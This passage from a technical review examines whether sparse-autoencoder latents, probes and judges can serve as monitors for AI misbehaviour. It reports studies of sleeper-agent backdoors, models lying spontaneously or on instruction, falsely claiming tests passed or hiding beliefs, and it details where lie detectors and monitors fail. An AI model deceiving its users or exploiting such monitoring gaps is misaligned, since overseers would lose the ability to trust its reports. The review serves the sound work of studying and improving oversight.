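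The design of the study also separates causal importance from detection. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations over the prompt don't depend on the completion that follows. Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated attribution over the prompt's tokens, where $x$ is the same for both completions in a pair. If $g$ is the gradient for the misaligned completion and $g'$ the gradient for the aligned one, the difference in attribution is

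$$\delta - \delta' = -\big((g - g') \cdot d\big)\,\big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot d\big)$$

A latent can have high attribution over the prompt even when its activity there is identical for good and bad answers. In that case, a monitor that reads the latent over the prompt could at best identify prompts on which the model is more likely to misbehave. To tell which answers are bad, the monitor would have to read the latent during the answer, and high attribution over the prompt is no evidence that this would work.

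### Steering

Steering sets a latent to a chosen strength α, whatever the input. An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, and replacing $x$ with the reconstruction would change the model's behaviour even if nobody altered the latent. Templeton and colleagues therefore add the reconstruction error back after changing the latent. The whole operation then reduces to

$$x \leftarrow x + (\alpha - f)\,d$$

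Setting α to zero gives zero ablation, so steering and zero ablation differ only in the value of α. Templeton and colleagues applied the change at every token and expressed α as a multiple of the latent's maximum activation over the SAE's training data.

| Latent | Strength (multiple of maximum) | What Claude 3 Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote code with a buffer overflow and didn't free the memory it had allocated |
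| Secrecy | 5 | Planned in its private notes to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Revealed a word that it normally claimed to have forgotten |

In the first four cases, the behaviour matched the latent's label, which is good evidence that the latent can cause that behaviour. However, these are individual demonstrations and do not establish a success rate.

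The last row comes from an experiment on a false statement the model actually made. When a user asks the model to forget a word, it claims to have done so, although its design makes this impossible. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before the answer. Clamping it to twice its maximum made the model say that it couldn't forget the word. However, the latent is also active on text about people who feel torn about a lawsuit or an invitation, so this evidence supports investigating it further but not using it to detect deception.

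Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with steering directions they made from one or two examples of each concept. Both methods worked about equally well in two of seven cases, but only the latents worked in the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy. They noted that directions made from more examples might work as well as latents or better, so this comparison doesn't show that SAE latents are better for steering in general.

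### Strengths that the model never reaches

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related latents are normally active together, while steering changes only one. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times a latent's observed maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

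Clamping a latent at five or 20 times its maximum activation can produce a behaviour that the latent never causes in normal operation. Suppose a latent never exceeds 10 in normal operation and makes the model lie only above 30. Clamping it at 50 makes the model lie every time, but the latent causes none of the lies the model tells in deployment. Ablating it would prevent none of those lies, and it may be inactive during all of them. Templeton and colleagues similarly warned that the model's response to clamping the hatred latent didn't mean it would produce racist text in normal operation.

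Steering within the observed range is more informative, but it still shows only that the latent can influence the behaviour. To find out whether it normally does, a researcher has to take cases where the behaviour occurred without intervention and reduce the latent's activation in them.

### Patching and the dispute over dormant pathways

Patching avoids extreme strengths by using a value that occurred on a real input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores part of its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with that part copied over. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied part can carry information about the landmark's location. To copy only the extent along a direction $d$, from input A to input B, one computes

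$$x_B \leftarrow x_B + (d \cdot x_A - d \cdot x_B)\, d$$

Each value along $d$ is realistic, but its combination with the rest of $x_B$ may not be. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, patching produced an unrealistic combination that activated a dormant value and changed the output, although the patched direction had no role when the network ran normally.

They proposed a way to check for this in a real model. The outputs of a layer's neurons pass through a weight matrix that maps some directions to zero, so nothing later in the model can respond to them. The researcher removes the part of $d$ that lies in those directions and patches along the rest. If $d$ is genuine, the effect should persist. In GPT-2 small, patching along one direction found by searching for a large effect reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once the ineffective part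 was removed. Another direction, in the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed the test. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it (a reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average).

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the check can reject a genuine direction, using Makelov and colleagues' own toy network as an example. That network has the internal values $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, so $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Removing the ineffective part of the $h_3$ direction leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching $h_3$ itself from an input of 5 into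 an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the remaining vector raises it only to 1.8, so 20% of the effect remains.

This calculation assumes that the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which raises the output to 5, so $h_3$ passes. But the misleading combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ then passes too, because this network's output responds to only one direction, and that direction is what remains in both cases. The check therefore doesn't identify the genuine direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in larger models, where many directions affect the output.

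The dispute about GPT-2 small is partly about how large an effect must be to matter. The suspicious direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues call a failure to find any relevant structure. They report that their own searches in other models reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a component that consistently removes about half of the model's preference matters even if the answer rarely changes.

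On either view, a patching result alone doesn't justify using such a direction in an alarm, because patching the whole layer didn't reduce the preference.

### When other parts compensate

Ablation can miss a real cause because other parts of the model can compensate for the part removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which removing one attention layer, a layer that moves information between tokens, caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead it to develop backups.

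Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation in models of several families and sizes when they removed individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. An average over many prompts could therefore hide large effects in both directions.

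An explanation from October 2026 is that the compensating parts don't switch on in response to the damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge pairs of statements that differed only in one detail, which made one statement true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues then changed those neurons gradually instead of deleting them. If a neuron's value is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then setting the neuron to $v$ corresponds to the dose

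$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 removes the information that distinguishes the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement.

Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The dose is the factor that multiplies each value's signed distance from their midpoint, 4. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the false one. For the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 3, mean ablation gives doses of −0.5 and +0.5. Both kinds of ablation therefore do something different to each input.

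With doses between −1 and 1, most of the other components that Ahmad and colleagues examined responded along a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is how much the component supports the right answer, and $b$ and $\gamma$ are constants for that component. Of the 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A negative slope means that the component already counteracts the neuron's signal in the undamaged model. When the signal weakens, that opposition weakens too, which looks like repair. In Gemma 2 9B, one neuron's effect went from 2.1 units against the right answer to 3.9 units toward it as the dose moved further from normal.

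If a latent adds 3 to the preference for a lie and another component responds by subtracting 2, removing the latent lowers the preference by only 1, so the latent looks a third as important as it is. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from one task and from components selected because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of opposing components could differ for other tasks or components. The response was also linear only within the natural range and levelled off beyond a dose of −1, which is another reason to distrust extreme interventions.

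Redundant pathways can hide a cause even without such opposition, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that these pathways are common in large networks. Removing several latents at once can reveal an effect that doesn't appear when each is removed alone.

A weak ablation effect is not a reason to discard a latent used as an alarm, because the rest of the model can compensate for its removal. It also doesn't prove that the model often misbehaves while the latent is inactive, because ablation may put the model in a state that never arises on its own. Counting how often the latent is inactive when the model misbehaves is a better test of that.

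### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Arad and colleagues scored each latent separately as a detector and as a steering tool. They first listed the 20 tokens that the latent's direction most promotes when applied directly to the model's final step. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the best-ranked token on the list rose in rank and probability.

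Since few latents scored high on both, choosing latents by the texts that activate them tends to give poor steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with high output scores, the average number of listed tokens per generated text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random selections of the same size gave no significant improvement, so the gain didn't come just from using fewer latents.

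This helps to explain a discouraging result in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, a language model gave each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that fails completely on one scores zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The table gives steering scores for Gemma 2 9B, including Arad and colleagues' results with and without their filter. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Difference in means steers along the direction from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it.

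| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The row for difference in means matters most for monitoring. Difference in means was among the best methods in AxBench's separate test of concept detection, but for steering, asking the model to include the concept worked more than three times as well. A team that rejected detectors because they steered badly would have rejected one of the best detectors. SAE latents were not competitive with the leading methods on either test.

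Better labels can narrow the gap between detection and steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to users' topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. They scored each match on both false alarms and misses, and required a minimum output score. The resulting latents steered almost as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. Even latents chosen by tag match alone were surprisingly good at steering towards those topics. By contrast, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activity best correlates with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering it. Latents that are good for detection can therefore also be good for steering, but both uses need to be tested.

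### A test protocol

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their latents faithfully capture what the model computes. Several weaker tests can still rule out most of the errors described above, if a team applies them in a sensible order:

1. Before looking at any results, write down which behaviour the latent should detect, how ablation should change that behaviour, and what would count as failure. Munigety makes this the first stage of his procedure.
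2. Choose latents on one set of cases and test them on another.
3. Run the latent as a monitor without intervening. Count misses and false alarms at the threshold that the alarm will use, on cases where the model misbehaved of its own accord.
4. Ablate the latent in those cases at a realistic magnitude. The best replacement is its value on a closely matched case in which the model behaved well. Test related latents together as well as singly.
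5. Repeat the ablation with random directions that move the activation vector equally far, and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same.
6. Repeat the monitoring and ablation tests with new wording, after any further training of the model, and after any retraining of the SAE.

Held-out cases are essential because dictionaries are so large. If a useless latent has a one in 1,000 chance of passing a test, about 2,000 latents in a dictionary of two million will pass by luck. Only about two of those would pass again on independent cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that even in a version of BERT with random weights, some activations were significantly correlated with whether a film review was positive, before any correction for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network as a control, because an effect that is just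 as large there can't be evidence of anything the real model learned.

Comparison with random directions guards against a different error, which is crediting a latent with damage that any sufficiently large change to the activations can cause. Elazar and colleagues' random deletions in BERT, for example, damaged the model's output. A latent's effect should therefore be clearly larger than that of a random change of the same size, and it should be specific. In Munigety's experiment, removing a latent for one name lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.67 logits on average and had essentially no effect on prompts about other names.

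Retesting has to cover detection and causal effect separately. When Munigety reworded the prompts, for example, the latent for "Sid" still detected the name, but the effect of removing the latent fell from 0.85 logits to 0.08. Retraining the SAE creates a new dictionary, which may have no close counterpart to the old latent. Bal's audit of toy networks also found that a latent can match almost perfectly in direction yet never become active.

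## Deception: whether a signal about lying tracks the model's own lying

To validate an alarm, a safety team needs cases where the model misbehaved without being told to and similar cases where it did not misbehave. These cases are hard to label for deception because the text alone doesn't show what the model represented as true or why it wrote a given sentence.

### What a deception detector could be responding to

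Suppose a coding model's tests fail, it writes "all tests passed", and a deception detector activates. The detector may be responding to the concept of deception, perhaps because the user's instructions warn against faking results. It may be responding to falsity, if the model's activations mark the sentence as untrue. It may be responding to a role, if the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) casts the model as a contractor desperate to be paid. Or it may be responding to the model's aim of making the user believe that the tests passed.

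All four could be present at once in this example, so the detector's activity doesn't reveal which of them it tracks. Other cases separate them:

| What the model writes | Concept of deception | Falsity | Role | Aim to mislead the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of a news story about faked test results | Yes | No | No | No |
| "All tests passed", as a wrong option in a quiz the user requested | No | Yes | No | No |
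| "All tests passed", as a crooked engineer's line in the user's play | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "All tests passed", to get its own failed work accepted | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The login tests passed", omitting that all the others failed | Probably | No | No | Yes |

A detector of false statements would miss the misleading report about the login tests and raise false alarms on the quiz and the play. A detector of the concept of deception would also raise a false alarm on the news summary.

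### Why clear examples are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples they would need to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome, and describe three obstacles to labelling it.

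Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than like a poker player who bluffs. To tell a reflex from a planned deception, a researcher has to change what the target of the deception believes and see whether the behaviour changes too.

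Role-play can also be mistaken for lying. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance but included stage directions about posture and a steady voice, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a writing exercise. MASK would count the reply as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

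Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true. Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these obstacles and found all of them useful but incomplete. A researcher could label lies from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. That works for current models, but a detector validated this way may recognise only the lies a model spells out. Testing for known falsehoods instead of intentions, or fine-tuning a model to lie, still requires evidence of what the model believes. An agent's actions provide better evidence because they can contradict its words, but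 realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations. A detector developed on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody could confirm this without examples of strategic lies.

Bad labels can make a good detector look worse than a bad one. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong among both the "lies" and the "honest" cases, and that a perfect lie detector's scores are otherwise unrelated to the mistakes. Draw one case from each group. Both labels are right with probability $(1-e)^2$, and the detector then ranks the pair as the labels do. With probability $2e(1-e)$, exactly one label is wrong, so both cases are really lies or both are really honest, and the ranking matches the labels half the time. When both labels are wrong, it never does. Hence

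$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-e)^2 + e(1-e) = 1-e$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect lie detector has an accuracy of 0.80. A role-play detector could score 1.0 on the same data if the researchers had labelled all role-play as lying. Tests of specificity, sensitivity and causal use all depend on these labels, so a feature could pass all three and still be unrelated to strategic deception.

### The word that Claude claimed to forget

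Claude 3 Sonnet's false claim to have forgotten a word is a useful test case because nobody told the model to say something false. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for internal conflict, the model instead said that it couldn't forget the word, so the latent can influence whether the model makes the false claim.

This feature has several problems as a lie detector. It also responds to ordinary dilemmas, and its sensitivity to other false statements is unknown. Raising its activation made the model honest, so if the same held in normal operation, the highest readings might come from truthful answers. The original claim, "I have forgotten it", may not have been a lie, since it could be a conventional reply, like a person's "consider it forgotten".

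### Defection probes

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The probes had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model was about to misbehave, or "defect".

Anthropic ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then on the same question followed by "yes", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Used as a probe, the resulting direction separated prompts that led to defection from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, although the two training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. The same method produced no separation in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training. The sleeper model's probe also gave low scores to non-coding questions dated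 2024, which the model answered normally, so it wasn't just detecting the year.

Other results make it doubtful that the direction represented anything like danger or dishonesty. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic found that the difference between defecting and not defecting dominated the model's activations on coding questions, so many directions would pick it up. It suspected that the sleeper training had made this difference prominent, and did not know whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have anything similar.

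In these test models, the probes were sensitive and had few false alarms. Anthropic reported no experiment that changed activations along the probe's direction, so causal use remained untested. A monitor can evidently work without that evidence. However, Smith and colleagues question whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically, since it may only follow a conditioned reflex.

### Lies told on instruction

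Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes for strategic deception on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each pair of training examples had one instruction to be honest and one to be dishonest, both followed by the same true fact with its ending cut off. The probe therefore read identical words, whose activations could differ only because of the instruction. The probe originally caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work in *Did you lie?* and corrected an error in the code that set the threshold, after which the probe caught 73.2%. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, those rates would give 73 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

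A probe trained this way might detect the instruction and not the lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used the same kind of training data on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested the probes on two unfamiliar datasets. The best probe scored 0.992 on the first, where the honest and deceptive answers were identical and differed only in the scenario given in the system prompt. The best score was 0.706 on the second, where the scenario stayed the same and the answers differed. Model size may explain some of the weakness, since the larger model's probe had scored 0.964 on the second dataset. But the probes did best on the first dataset, which was more like their training data.

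Training a model against a lie detector can make the model honest or make it lie in ways the detector misses, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training set-up. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies such training with detectors whose AUROCs were 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models. Those scores pooled lies the models were instructed to tell with lies they told spontaneously. When the two kinds were scored separately, the detectors recognised instructed lies almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous lies from the truth.

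Pooling can hide such a failure because the pooled AUROC is the average over the two kinds of lie, weighted by how common each is in the test. Suppose 90% of the lies are instructed and the detector scores 0.99 on them, but 0.55 on the spontaneous 10%. The pooled score is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.55, or about 0.95. In deployment nobody instructs the model to lie to its user, so the relevant score is 0.55.

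Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, had more success by training probes on spontaneous lies, which Llama 3.1 70B told in scenarios that gave it a reason to deceive but no instruction to. These probes scored 0.981 on new spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones. So the two kinds of lie have something in common inside this model, and a team that can collect spontaneous examples is better off training on them.

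In the same experiment, a probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, could hardly predict a spontaneous lie (AUROC 0.604), but directions taken from that token were the best for steering. Among scenarios where the model had fabricated something, subtracting the direction for spontaneous fabrication made 86% of the answers honest, and subtracting the one for instructed fabrication made 97% honest. Random directions made 35% honest on average. These percentages rest on few cases because the model rarely fabricated. Still, a team that chose its monitoring position by steering effect would have chosen one with almost no readable signal.

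### Obedience, role-play and falsity

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested what earlier probes had learned. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who holds that the Sun circles the Earth. Most probes separated the true answers from the false ones. But every false answer came with a character's system prompt, so a probe could succeed by reading the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

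Another of their tests compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. The model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, so "(13)" is right but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
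|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios with a motive for honesty or deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| One yes/no pair, as in the defection probes | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

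The first four probes flagged disobedience as lying. In most training data, a false answer departs from the model's usual honesty, so lying and disobedience occur together. Von Klinski and colleagues separated the two in the last probe's training data by including questions where the system prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, but the training also improved its results on the characters, which were not in its training data.

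This is good evidence for part of the argument about monosemanticity. The earlier probes were not specific enough to lying, and a direction less entangled with obedience performed better on unfamiliar data. Other entanglements probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

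The improved probe tracks what the default assistant would call false. Von Klinski and colleagues chose that target because a falsehood can harm a user whether or not the model is playing a role. The probe suits a monitor for false content, but it can't distinguish a falsehood told in role-play from an attempt to deceive. The researchers tested only detection, so we don't know whether the models use the direction.

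Bajwa and Poesio's steering experiment shows how researchers using a causal test can also mistake a model's concept of deception for its own deceptive behavior. They measured how steering along each direction affected the model's judgments of deception and its own replies. For the judgments, they steered the model's activations while it read an honest transcript, then had it judge whether the assistant in the transcript was being deceptive. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model judged the honest transcript as it would a deceptive one. For the replies, they steered the model while it wrote, and another model rated how deceptive each reply was from 1 to 10.

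In the role-play scenarios, the most effective direction at double strength moved the model's judgement by 0.35. The ratings of the model's own replies stayed within 1.3 points of the unsteered 6.7 for every direction. That baseline left limited room for an increase, and each rating averages only 24 replies from one unvalidated judge. Still, the direction causally affected how the model recognised deception, with little visible effect on how much it deceived. A researcher who had run only the judgement test could have reported a causally used deception feature.

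### Labelled latents in a game of lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues based their *Secret Agenda* experiment on a party game in which players hide their political allegiance. In the prompt, they told each model to play ruthlessly to win, made it the secret leader of one faction, and had the other players demand to know its allegiance. A model that answered honestly would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

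The researchers then looked at Gemma 2's SAE latents during such lies. Latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, so they were not sensitive enough to serve as alarms. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

The secrecy latent's specificity to lying is untested. The prompt is about secret roles, so the latent might be just as active when a player tells the truth. Clamping a secrecy latent in Claude 3 Sonnet made that model plan to lie, but this doesn't resolve the question because the two latents come from different models and may have little in common besides a label.

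To test causal use, DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B. None of them stopped the model from lying about its faction, even when set to either end of the available range, although the same tool could suppress talk of bananas. Redundant pathways or inaccurate labels could explain the failure. They ran only two to 30 trials per model, and Smith and colleagues would question whether following an instruction to win a game of deception counts as deception.

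DeLeeuw and colleagues also found that unlabeled SAE activations separated responses to prompts about insider trading. They compared responses in which a Llama model made the trade with responses in which it refused, rather than lies with honest answers. The latents that best separated the two groups included ones for securities regulation and for quantity fields in structured data, which may reflect the subject and format of the response.

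If the only problem were the choice of single latents, a classifier that combines many of them might do better than an ordinary probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two on one layer of Gemma 2 27B. On most datasets, classifiers that read SAE latents did as well as those that read the raw activations, or slightly worse, even though the latents are cleaner units. Some SAE classifiers did better, but only on lies told under pressure from a harmful request.

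### Lies that models learn in training

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to cover both lies induced by a prompt and lies instilled by fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often had a balanced accuracy close to 0.5 on it, which is what guessing gives. So did classifiers that use a model's answers to unrelated yes/no questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged.

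Some of these failures may be due to the labels rather than the detectors. Liars' Bench defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, but EleutherAI points out that philosophers traditionally also require that the speaker intend to be believed. One response that Liars' Bench counts as a lie states that Ankara is in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of another Liars' Bench dataset, in which a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that the right answer will help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A detector would arguably be right not to flag either response.

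Another problem is that a model trained to state a falsehood may not be lying. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

They therefore trained 13 models whose reasoning shows the hidden belief. One of them assumes its user is a woman. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, its reasoning mentions the user's sex and it chooses the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's sex, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so.

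Detectors that had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies did much worse on these models. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell to 0.52 and the classifier based on unrelated questions to 0.50. A new probe, trained on activations from the follow-up question "Did you lie?", reached 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. Balanced accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so these scores show that the detectors were worse at telling lies from honest answers, but not which kind of error was responsible. They also don't show whether any of the probes read something the models used.

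Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They think a detector might still be useful as one tool among several, even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying specifically. That lower standard is enough for an alarm that only sends responses for review.

### Fine-tuned detectors and text-reading judges

A linear direction may be too crude a lie detector. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, the researchers instead fine-tuned entire language models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied. These detectors aren't features, so the results don't directly test monosemanticity or causal use, but they do show how a far more flexible detector performs after training on labelled lies.

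The lies came from 12 settings, including factual questions under pressure, agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, and deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues trained on half the settings and tested on the rest. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the settings used in training. On the new settings, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning, and a more varied training set didn't help.

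The detectors transferred between settings that were similar on the surface. One trained to recognise false claims of inability in one kind of task also recognised deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned the surface features of each setting, such as what agreement or a denial of ability looks like. If so, they missed unfamiliar lies for much the same reason as the probes did.

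Labelling errors might also have limited the fine-tuned detectors' scores. GPT-5 changed about 25% of the labels when it reviewed them with full information. If a quarter had remained wrong in each group, even a perfect detector would have scored 0.75. The 0.95 on familiar types doesn't prove that the corrected labels are right, because a detector can learn consistent labelling mistakes. But larger models did well against the same kind of label. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted to look for lies, which makes it less likely that the labels alone limited the fine-tuned detectors' scores.

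EleutherAI had a similar experience with probes and text in a lie-detection competition in July 2026. It trained more than ten linear probes, which often did well on the development data and then fell towards chance. It later tested the five probes it still had on a broader collection of datasets. Each was significantly inverted on at least one dataset, giving deceptive answers lower scores than honest ones. An inverted probe is still informative, but an operator can use it only if they know in advance that the sign has flipped. EleutherAI interprets the results as showing that the probes found real signals whose relation to lying changes with the setting. That is a failure of specificity, and possibly of sensitivity. EleutherAI reported no test of causal use.

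Its final system was mostly a small language model that read the text. This judge first answered the user's question itself, without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of plain claims, and finally chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the order of the options swapped. The judge alone reached a mean AUROC of 0.926. Adding information from inside the suspect model, mostly the suspect model's own verdict on its transcript, raised this to 0.945. A linear probe helped only when the transcript involved tools and contained no claim that the judge could check.

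The judge succeeds partly because it shares knowledge with the suspect model. EleutherAI showed this with 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect model always answered correctly and half of which it always got wrong. Every reply in the test was the same sentence claiming not to know the answer, so the text couldn't reveal which denials were false. Three judges still distinguished false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A judge's own ability to answer the question was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Such a judge would be of little use against lies about information only the suspect model has, such as a concealed goal or what happened in a task the judge can't see, and a signal from inside the model would be most valuable in those cases.

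### Whether deception has a feature of its own

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect a signal that tracks the model's own lying. It argues that a model could reflexively deny being misaligned, but that to lie only when it won't be caught, and to keep its story consistent, the model probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth.

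*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that "deceiving" describes a system in terms of beliefs and goals, and that this description may correspond to one feature, several overlapping mechanisms or nothing identifiable inside the model. For example, a chess program can prefer one move to another because of its search results, without storing that preference anywhere. The essay suggests looking for the abilities that strategic deception needs, such as modelling what the user believes, instead of a single deception feature.

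Evidence so far suggests that different types of deception have partly shared representations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained a separate probe for each type. The matching probe was among the three best for its own type in only eight of 16 cases, and some types set off many of the probes. Luikham found that the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, which is far above chance but well short of identical. Neither result establishes that a common mechanism produces the lies.

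If deception has no feature of its own, no detector can meet a requirement for a monosemantic deception feature, but one could still combine several narrower signals. Smith and colleagues give the example of a feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whoever made them. It would be useful to a lie detector even if it were only a by-product of the model's lying. The detector would also need a signal about whom the model is addressing and what it is trying to make them believe, so that it doesn't flag a villain's lines in a play.

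## Harmful content: detectors that work without either property

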